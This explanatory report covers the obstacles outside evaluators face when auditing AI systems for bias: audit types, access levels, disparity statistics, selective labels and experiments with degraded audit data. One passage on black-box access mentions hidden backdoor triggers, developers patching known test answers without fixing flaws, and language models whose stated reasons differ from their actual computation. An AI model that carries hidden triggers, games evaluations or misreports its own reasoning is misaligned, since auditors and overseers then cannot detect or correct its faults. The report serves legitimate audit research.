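# Obstacles to the External Evaluation of AI Behaviour and Bias

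## Who evaluates AI from outside and what they need

External evaluators test AI systems from outside the organisations that built or run them. They include academic researchers, journalists, civil society groups, regulators and hired auditors. They want to know whether a system makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people unequally, and why. The systems they test include software that ranks job applicants, estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, or answers questions in a chat window. Companies usually keep the workings of these systems private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly for security, so what evaluators can find out depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

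### Kinds of audit

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against a set of criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own product. In a second-party audit, it hires a contractor to do so. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation or any other tie to it.

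Hiring software has undergone both first- and second-party audits. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, though companies seldom publish the results of first-party audits. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors for the candidate-screening company pymetrics, audited its tool by examining the code and running it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited another screening company, HireVue, using documents and interviews, and HireVue put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The best-known third-party audit is probably by the newsroom ProPublica, which in 2016 analysed a reoffending score sold to US courts and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

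Auditors with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock explained that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while third-party auditors, who do tell the public what they find, have the least access.

The literature uses the labels "external" and "third-party" inconsistently. Pymetrics marketed its audit as "third-party", and many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve "external" for hired auditors. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits has been important but does not conventionally count as an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in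 *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" more loosely, for independent assessors who may work under contract. They report that most such assessments of the leading general-purpose systems rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access do so through one-off private contracts, and can then influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. By the definitions above, an evaluator under such a contract is not a third party.

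### The model and the system around it

In a job-screening tool like the one Cen and Alur sketch, software sorts each application into a job category, a model gives it a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a recommendation. For example, applicants who score 0.5 or above might advance.

The model is only the part that computes the score, using patterns it learned from training data. The deployed system also includes everything else that shapes the result: the threshold, the screen on which a recruiter reads the recommendation, and the recruiter, who may overrule it. It may also include a filter that discards applications before the model scores them. If the employer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, different people advance, even though the model has not changed.

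Most evaluation work covers only the model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They also searched for AI audits that treat how components are joined as central, and narrowed 4,259 documents, including duplicates, to 58. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a system can fail because of how it collects data or how its parts fit together, even when the model does what its developers designed it to do. Laws that require audits can also leave the scope of the audit unclear. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur note that its rules do not settle whether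 the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the standard vocabulary for what an evaluator can see.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. For the screening tool, that might mean submitting two CVs that are identical except for the name and seeing which advance. If a system is open to the public, anyone can try this without the company's permission. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that auditors can examine a system's behaviour without the provider's approval, but need the provider's collaboration for a broader audit that includes governance and documentation.

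Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. Suppose the two CVs score 0.51 and 0.49. A black-box evaluator sees one acceptance and one rejection, while a grey-box evaluator also sees that the scores were nearly equal.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and train the model further to see what changes. With the screening model, an evaluator could trace which parts of a CV affect the score and search systematically for CVs that the model scores wrongly.

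Outside-the-box access is access to the training data, documentation, code, logs and internal test results that surround a model. Here it might include the past hiring decisions from which the model learned, a memo on why the employer chose 0.5, and the vendor's own comparison of scores for men and women. It is separate from access to the model itself, since an evaluator with only the documents cannot run queries and one with all the weights may know nothing about the data.

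Each kind of material supports different conclusions. Cen and Alur argue that training data can suggest a problem but cannot establish one, because developers can train very different models from the same data. The training procedure shows the objective developers gave the system. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed objective gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, and the public learned of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider watching the feed might have noticed angrier posts but not the fivefold weighting, which was set in the company's code.

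Only the trained model shows how the tool will treat an applicant, so Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. How much more they need is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets auditors query the model, falls well short. In practice, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and civil society groups typically have black-box access, trusted auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access, while internal teams have the most access.

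### Measures of disparity

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, so it is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it passes. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. Failing the test prompts closer scrutiny, but passing does not prove that a tool is fair.

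The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the underlying law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, may apply to hiring tools that use AI. New York's rules require auditors to report selection rates and impact ratios.

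The Guidelines' future is uncertain. They were still in effect in June 2026, when the Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), on the ground that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind part of the Guidelines from January 2027. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the lawyer Christopher Patrick noted that the opinion changes neither statute nor regulation, and that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Whatever happens to the Guidelines, their arithmetic is useful to an evaluator.

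An impact ratio does not measure whether the decisions were right. To judge that, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning the real outcomes against which to check predictions. In this example, the ground truth is whether each applicant could do the job. Suppose that 50 of the men and 50 of the women could, and that the tool advances 40 of those men and 30 of those women, plus 10 incapable applicants from each group. Its false negative rate, the share of capable applicants it rejects, is 20% for men and 40% for women. Its false positive rate, the share of incapable applicants it advances, is 20% for both groups.

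If instead 50 men and 40 women could do the job, and the tool advances exactly those people, the impact ratio is still 0.8 but every error rate is zero. The impact ratio and error rates measure different things, and error rates are harder to obtain because an employer never learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

Error rates can conflict with other measures too. When ProPublica reported the gap in false positives, the developer of the COMPAS reoffending score replied that the score was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has first defined fairness.

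### Detection, cause and responsibility

An evaluator who finds that 50 men and 40 women advanced does not yet know why. The model may have learned from years of hiring decisions that favoured men. A filter may discard CVs with a long gap in employment before the model scores them, and more of the women may have such a gap. The threshold may fall just above the scores of many women. Recruiters may overrule the tool more often in men's favour, or the men who applied that month may have had more of the experience the job requires. Any of these can produce the same result, but the remedies differ, since retraining the model would not fix a problem caused by the filter.

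An evaluator can use queries to test whether an input affects a system's output. If changing only the name on a CV changes the recommendation, the name caused the change. This test does not show which component responded to the name or how that component came to do so. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an evaluator study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

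In this example, the vendor trained the model but the employer set the threshold, so either might blame the other for a failure. Davis and colleagues observe that companies which build products on another firm's model may be responsible for failures despite having little control over that model. They add that the EU's AI Act is unclear about how much such a company must modify the model before it takes on legal obligations. Intent also matters in much of US law, and Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal it.

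| Question | What an evaluator must have | For the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a disparity or failure? | Queries or records of past decisions; demographic data, to compare groups; real outcomes, for error rates | Who advanced, each applicant's sex, and later job performance |
| What causes it? | Training data; deployment settings; a way to test components separately | Past hiring decisions, the filter's rules, the threshold, and recruiters' overrides |
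| Who is responsible? | Deployment settings and their history; contracts; records of what each party knew | Who chose 0.5, and whether the vendor had warned the employer |

Evaluators further down the table need more. Inputs and outputs may be enough for an evaluator who asks only whether a tool has produced discriminatory outcomes, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Even then, demographic data is usually what is missing, because many organisations never recorded it.

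In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that workers who allege disparate impact must identify the specific employment practice that caused it; a statistical imbalance in the workforce is not enough. Congress left that requirement in place when it amended the law in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel now maintains that plaintiffs must meet it when they file their complaint. At that point they have usually seen none of the employer's internal records, where the evidence of cause tends to be.

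Evaluators face technical, institutional and legal hurdles. A deployed system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The company holds the records and largely decides who sees them and on what terms. Researchers may also face claims of copyright infringement, breach of contract or circumvention of a site's terms of service, which NTIA lists among the main risks of outside access. The following sections cover the evidence by kind, starting with statistical argument and controlled experiments, then tests of live systems, internal records, published audits and statutory data requests, and finally surveys and legal and contractual cases.

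## What statistics can and cannot recover from outputs

The screening tool in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An external evaluator can see from those figures that there was a ten-point gap among these 200 people, but cannot tell whether it would persist with more applicants, what caused it, or whether the tool was wrong about the people it rejected. Even a skilled evaluator would need data beyond the outputs to answer these questions.

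### Sampling error

Another 200 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap by chance. The standard error (SE) measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample to the next. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people,

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The standard error here is √(0.25/100 + 0.24/100) = 0.07, or seven points, so z = 0.10/0.07, or about 1.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens only about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The ten-point gap is therefore not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 24 points, so the data are compatible with a tool that slightly favours women and with one that strongly favours men. The interval for the impact ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the sample is too small to show whether the tool's true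 ratio is above or below four-fifths.

An evaluator who wants to detect a gap of this size needs more people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for working out how many. With two groups of equal size,

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 384 people per group. This number rises quickly as the gap shrinks. If a regulator tolerated a five-point gap and the evaluator had to show that the true gap was larger, n would quadruple to about 1,537 per group.

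Small groups are the main difficulty. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 384 members to compare with an equal number of other applicants requires a pool of about 19,200. If the evaluator instead compares the group with everyone else in the pool, they can estimate the majority's selection rate almost exactly, and about 192 members from a pool of 9,600 are enough. Few jobs attract that many applicants. An evaluator can combine several positions, but doing so can hide a gap or create one.

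Comparing error rates between groups usually takes larger samples than comparing selection rates. Only capable applicants count towards a false negative rate, so if half of each group is capable, detecting a gap between 50% and 40% takes 768 people per group instead of 384. Singh and colleagues found that, for an income-prediction model trained on US census survey data, testing for a gap in true positive rates (the share of real positives that the model gets right) took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in selection rates.

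Combining traits makes the groups smaller still. If half of the 2% group are women, an evaluator needs a pool twice as large to study those women. Combining traits also adds comparisons. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, and so 29 comparisons with a reference group. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, a perfectly fair tool has a 77% chance of failing at least one. The usual correction requires stronger evidence from each test, which here roughly doubles the sample needed per group. Cen and Alur point out that the same problem arises when auditors check several criteria or repeat an audit over time.

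A better statistical test can detect differences that a weaker one would miss in the same small sample. *FairTree* (2026) compared two methods of detecting differences in a model's errors between groups, using simulated samples of 500 people. One method kept high power when the smaller group was 20% of the sample, while the other had low power at every group size. That smaller group had 100 people, so the result may not hold for a group that makes up 2% of the sample, which would have ten.

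Rare failures are hard to study for the same reason. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 queries, an evaluator needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. A thousand queries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. An evaluator would need about 23,500 queries per group to establish that a failure is twice as common for one group as for another, at 2 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000.

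Black-box access can make such numbers feasible, since an evaluator can invent as many inputs as the budget allows. Cen and Alur add that choosing each query based on the previous answers gives a more powerful test than fixing the whole list in advance. But invented applicants may not resemble real ones. Singh and colleagues warn that when a sample does not match the target population, the conclusions apply only to the population actually sampled.

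### Different causes, identical outputs

More data would establish the size of the gap but not its cause. Two hypothetical employers, Alder and Birch, each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At each, half of the men and half of the women can do the job. Each employer sets a skills test with high, middle and low grades, and trains a model on past staff, who resemble the applicants, to predict success from grade and sex. Each model advances anyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 50%.

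At Alder, the test works equally well for men and women, but managers recorded only two out of every three successes by women. Of the women with a middle grade, 60% can do the job but only 40% are recorded as successful, so the model rejects women with that grade.

At Birch, the records are accurate but the test is noisier for women. It gives the 40 strongest-looking women a high grade and assigns the other 60 middle or low grades more or less at random. Only 14 of those 60 can do the job, so a woman with a middle grade has about a 23% chance of success, and the model rejects her.

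| Grade | Applicants | Men able to do the job | Women able, at Alder | Women able, at Birch | Decision at both employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 men, 40 women | 36 | 36 | 36 | Men and women advance |
| Middle | 10 men, 10 women | 6 | 6 | about 2 | Only men advance |
| Low | 50 men, 50 women | 8 | 8 | about 12 | Nobody advances |

Both tools advance 50 men and 40 women. Their error rates match too, since each rejects 16% of the capable men and 28% of the capable women. Black-box queries cannot tell the tools apart either, because both return the same decision for every combination of grade and sex.

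The two employers need different remedies. Alder should correct its records and retrain the model, which would advance the ten women with a middle grade, six of whom can do the job. Birch's records are fine, but it needs a better test. If Birch advanced the women with a middle grade, its selection rates would be equal, but only about two of the ten women added could do the job. An evaluator could tell the employers apart by finding out how women with a middle grade perform at work, but neither employer hires any of them.

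Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved a related result about risk scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They describe two scenarios, which are easiest to picture with a lender. In the first, the best available score combines a borrower's financial history with the borrower's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the best score is the borrower's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Scoring people by group looks like profiling, but it is less clear that scoring them by wealth does.

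Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Each group's scores follow the same mixture of two bell curves in both, and a given score implies the same chance of repayment. No test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the scenarios, however much data the evaluator has. They argue that seeing the input features adds little unless the evaluator makes assumptions about what the features mean or what causes what.

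Queries can do better in a case like the lender's, where an evaluator could change the language on an application and keep everything else the same, just as one might change only the name on a CV. The tools at Alder and Birch, however, differ only in why they behave as they do.

### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a disparity into parts that have different remedies. They start from each group's average error and imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Each group's error then has three components.

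Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias (B) is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. This is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. Variance (V) is the error that arises because predictions change with the particular training sample. For groups 0 and 1, the disparity is

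|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where its typical prediction is wrong.

If most of the disparity comes from bias, the developer may need a more flexible model, since a simple one can fit one group well and another badly. Variance often indicates too few training examples from one group, which the developer can fix by collecting more. If the cause is noise, the developer needs new features that better predict the outcome for the group with the higher error. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can remove the disparity without using more information or adding bias or variance.

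Experiments by Chen and colleagues show why it matters to diagnose the cause of a gap. A model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and they estimated that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap. More data helped less in predicting whether people earned over $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, but they projected that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain men's salaries in those jobs better than women's, and that finer job categories could help.

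These analyses require more than outputs. To estimate variance, an evaluator has to retrain the model on resampled training data, which requires access to the data and the training procedure. To estimate noise, the evaluator needs each person's features and real outcome, and Chen and colleagues say that even with these, no method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without assumptions about the data. Bias is also difficult to estimate because it depends on knowing the best possible predictor. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that this predictor is typically unavailable, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. Comparing two models is easier because noise is the same for both and cancels out, so an evaluator can estimate how much their biases differ.

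The decomposition also depends on accurate labels, which Alder lacks. Chen and colleagues place historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work. Measured against the truth, the tools at Alder and Birch each make 16 errors per 100 men and 18 per 100 women. At Birch, no tool could make fewer than 18 errors on women with those grades, so the excess is due to noise. At Alder, a well-trained tool would make only 16. But an evaluator who took the managers' records as the truth would find that Alder's model already predicts those records as well as the grades allow. The evaluator would then attribute the excess to noise and recommend a better test, which would leave the faulty records in place.

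### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even accurate records usually include outcomes only for the people who were selected. A bank cannot see whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a court cannot see whether a defendant held until trial would have returned if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means outcomes.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that an evaluator can estimate selection rates directly because they do not depend on outcomes. Error rates do, and outcomes are missing for rejected applicants. At Alder and Birch, 36 of the 40 women who advanced turn out to be capable, but it is unknown how many of the 60 rejected women are. The tool's false negative rate for women could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 60 is capable, to 60/96, or 62.5%, if all of them are. For men the range is zero to 54%. The records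 therefore do not show whether the tool rejects capable women more often than capable men, or whether it rejects any capable applicants at all. More applicants would not narrow these ranges, because the outcomes of those rejected would still be missing.

The outcomes of selected people can also mislead. Alder's tool holds women to a higher standard because of the faulty records, while Birch's requires the same true chance of success from everyone. With both tools, 90% of the women and 84% of the men who advanced are capable, so these percentages might wrongly suggest that Birch's tool also holds women to a higher standard.

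Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that attempts to correct a lending model can fail when outcomes are known only for approved applicants. If lenders screened one group more harshly, the members they approved will be unusually good borrowers. A developer can then equalise error rates among approved borrowers and still leave the model unfair to that group across all applicants. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this correction always set a higher approval threshold for the disadvantaged group than a correction based on everyone's outcomes would have.

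Any method that fills in the missing outcomes must make an assumption about the people who were rejected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that without further assumptions the data do not determine disparity measures that depend on true outcomes. The most common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, those rejected would have done as well as those selected. Under that assumption, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) can estimate exactly what trade-offs between accuracy and fairness are possible, provided that every kind of person has some chance of selection. Without the missing-at-random assumption, the data give only a range for those trade-offs.

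Both conditions can fail. A recruiter may have rejected someone after a poor interview that the data do not record, so applicants who look similar in the data were not actually similar. A strict rule may also exclude some people entirely. No woman with a middle grade advances at Alder or Birch, so there are no comparable women to extrapolate from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in such cases, even when the data record everything that influenced the decision.

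Other methods use differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release defendants whom strict judges would detain, so researchers can observe more outcomes among their defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this variation to compare algorithms with human judges, and Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, rely on the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. These methods work only if lenient and strict judges get similar cases. They are also hard to apply to an automated tool that uses one threshold for everyone, since there may be no lenient version to compare it with.

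Researchers can also substitute an outcome they do observe, such as default on a different loan, if they are willing to assume how closely it tracks the missing one. Or they can ask how wrong their assumptions would have to be before the conclusion changed, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy did in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). They studied 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which were funded. Among funded applicants, the mean squared error of a credit score they built was 24% higher for people below the median income than for people above it.

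Explaining that gap away requires assuming that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. The finding is therefore fairly robust, but whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible is a judgement about lending that the data cannot settle. The result also depended on the measure. Rambachan and colleagues found almost no difference between the income groups in how well the score ranked people by risk. They worked with the bank, and an evaluator without such a partnership would have no applicant records to analyse.

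### When a disparity is enough

An evaluator does not always need to know what caused a disparity. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. In a bias audit, the null hypothesis might be that the gap in selection rates is no larger than the law allows. Disparate impact concerns a system's results rather than how it produced them, so Cen and Alur suggest that black-box access may be enough if the auditor also knows the population on which to test the tool. On this view, the disparate impact case against Alder is the same as the case against Birch.

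The presumption also determines whom scarce data disadvantage. If an auditor presumes compliance and has data on only 100 men and 100 women, a ten-point gap is not enough to reject that presumption, so the company passes. Cen and Alur observe that a company then has little reason to release more data. If the company must instead prove that its gap is below five points, it would fail even if the same number of records showed no gap, because a true gap of up to about 12 points would still be plausible. The company would then have a reason to disclose more.

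New York's rules for audits of hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify the null hypothesis. As Cen and Alur point out, a statistically significant result can count against a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that a tool is fair, and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce a significant finding of fairness.

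A disparity may be enough to open a case in US employment law, but it does not decide one. Workers must also identify the practice that caused it. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Liu and colleagues note that even if this defence succeeds, the practice is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Both the employer's defence and the comparison with alternatives depend on how well a tool predicts performance, so the missing outcomes are a problem here too.

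Liu and colleagues show that an evaluator can sometimes determine that a better alternative to the current tool exists, even without outcomes for the applicants who were not selected. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the data may be enough to show that the current tool does not strike the best available balance, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their method then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. The evaluator needs the features of all applicants and the outcomes of those selected, and the employer usually holds both.

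## Experiments that vary what the auditor is given

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum. They disagree about how much extra access helps. Neither paper measures this, but several research groups have since tried to. Most of these groups start with systems whose disparities or faults they already know, give simulated auditors different materials, and compare the answers.

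### The arguments about queries

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators must guess which inputs matter because nobody can test them all. Evaluators tend to miss failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes how the system behaves. They can show that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can rule out all failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself helps little, because its stated reasons often differ from the computation that produced the answer.

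An evaluator with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for failures directly instead of by trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, by working on an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. An evaluator with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which can bring back harmful abilities the developer tried to remove.

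The main example is a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An evaluator who suspects nothing is wrong and can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it does not seem to do this. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no record of the user's politics, which is stronger evidence that it does not adapt its answers to them. Outside-the-box material, such as training data and development records, is more useful for finding causes because it lets an evaluator trace a problem to a particular dataset or decision.

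Cen and Alur favour queries partly for practical reasons. An auditor can run the same test on different systems, and again after the developer replaces the model, without seeing trade secrets or needing much technical skill. Queries can also cover situations that have not yet arisen. To test a human hiring team this way, an auditor would have to give everyone on it a set of trial applications, and the recruiters could behave better than usual. Cen and Alur maintain that software answers an auditor as it would answer anyone else. That holds only if the company does not interfere, and they list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work. They also accept that queries do not show whether a developer followed good practice, or whether the system erred in one person's case.

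One objection to deeper access is that secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues reply that a company could run an evaluator's analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or admit evaluators to a secure site. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person.

### Incomplete records

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) had simulated auditors measure whether a model's predictions differ between racial groups, one of the simplest tasks in the field. They used two public US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance.

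For each dataset, the researchers trained a model on 70% of the records and audited it with the other 30%, repeating this over 100 random splits. They used the full 30% to compute a 95% confidence interval for the true gap, then degraded the audit data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that interval. Since the racial gaps in both models were fairly small, they also built versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

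| What the auditor receives | How the auditor measures the gap | Kinds of data loss tested |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | Directly from the totals | Small samples; privacy noise |
| Individual records, with predictions or the ability to query the model | From the records and predictions | Small samples; missing features; missing values; synthetic records |
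| Individual records, and the model's type and settings | By training a copy of the model and auditing the copy | Small samples; missing features; missing values; synthetic records |

Real auditors have worked with each of these levels of access. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals when it investigated a childcare-benefit fraud model in 2021, and ProPublica had individual records with COMPAS scores. The French group La Quadrature du Net built a copy of a family-benefit fraud model in 2023 because it could not query the original.

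In small samples, the wrong group sometimes appeared to be disadvantaged. In the parole data the true gap was −0.07, and a negative gap means that the model disadvantaged Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and 25% of samples of 500, gave a positive gap, so an auditor using one of these samples would have reported that the model slightly disadvantaged white people. This mistake was very unlikely with the large artificial gaps, but small samples could still badly misstate the size of the gap.

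Those error rates are higher than sampling error alone would produce. The parole model labels about 70% of people as likely reoffenders, so by the standard-error formula in the previous section, about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 4% or 5% of samples of 500 should have the wrong sign. The extra errors probably arise because the simulation retrains the model for each split and resamples the records within each sample. An auditor of one fixed model would probably get the sign wrong less often.

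If an auditor queries the model with records that lack some of its features, a larger sample does not make up for the missing features. The data holder may have removed them to protect privacy, or the records may come from a source that never had them. Zaccour and colleagues found that a few unimportant features could be missing without changing an auditor's conclusion, but the loss of a single important one could mislead the auditor. Where the true gap was large, missing features pushed the estimate towards zero. The auditor may not notice, because the full list of features is often secret. A company can avoid the problem by running the model on complete records first and sending the auditor the predictions along with the incomplete records. This protects the measurement of the gap, but someone looking for its cause would still want to know every feature the model uses.

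Missing values distort the results if they fall mainly on one group. The researchers deleted values of the five most important features only from the disadvantaged group's records. With 1% of these values missing, 72% of estimates stayed within the reference range if the auditor had the model's predictions, but only 25% did if the auditor had to train a copy of the model. Auditors who train a copy also need more data, because they use most of their records for training. For the parole model, they would need about 160% more records to bring at least 90% of estimates into the reference range. They must also know the type and settings of the company's model, which a company that refuses access is unlikely to tell them.

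In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, Zaccour and colleagues advise readers to take a worrying disparity seriously even if the data behind it is imperfect, because incomplete data is more likely to hide a disparity than to exaggerate it. In their experiment, however, the auditor overestimated the gap when the model was close to fair and values were missing mainly from the disadvantaged group.

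### Privacy noise and synthetic records

Organisations often withhold records on privacy grounds, so Zaccour and colleagues also tested substitutes for real records. With differential privacy, an organisation can publish totals with random noise added, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular person is in the data. A smaller value of a number called epsilon means more noise and stronger privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tested a version in which the noise moves each count by an average of 1/epsilon.

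For the screening tool that advanced 50 men and 40 women, noise with an epsilon of 0.5 would move each count by about two people, which matters little. With an epsilon of 0.05, it would move each count by about 20, enough to hide or reverse the ten-person difference. The same noise would be trivial in a count of several thousand.

In the simulations, an epsilon of 0.05 still gave reliable estimates with more than 5,000 records, and Zaccour and colleagues consider lower values unlikely in practice. With 1,000 records, epsilon had to be about 0.5 or higher for reliable estimates. The noise is therefore harmless in most audits of large populations, but it can matter for small groups, including those an auditor creates by combining traits such as race and sex.

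Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations routinely publish noisy totals, since these protect individuals and reveal little about the model. But whoever prepares the totals decides which groups an auditor can compare, and the auditor cannot use the totals to look for the feature or threshold behind a gap.

Synthetic data could in principle restore that flexibility. A generator learns the statistical patterns in real records and produces artificial records that follow them. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, using each to make 100 artificial samples per dataset. With data from one of them, PrivBayes, the models looked fair whether the true gap was small or large. Estimates from the other three differed somewhat between the two cases, but never overlapped with the reference range when the gap was large. All four generators understated the gap whenever one existed, so an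 auditor who relied on them would tend to clear a biased model.

In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) compared fairness measures on real and synthetic versions of three datasets, including COMPAS. Their conclusion was more favourable: synthetic data allows meaningful audits. They used a different generator, based on a technique that won a 2018 competition run by the US standards agency NIST. It is designed to reproduce counts from the real data, such as the number of Black women.

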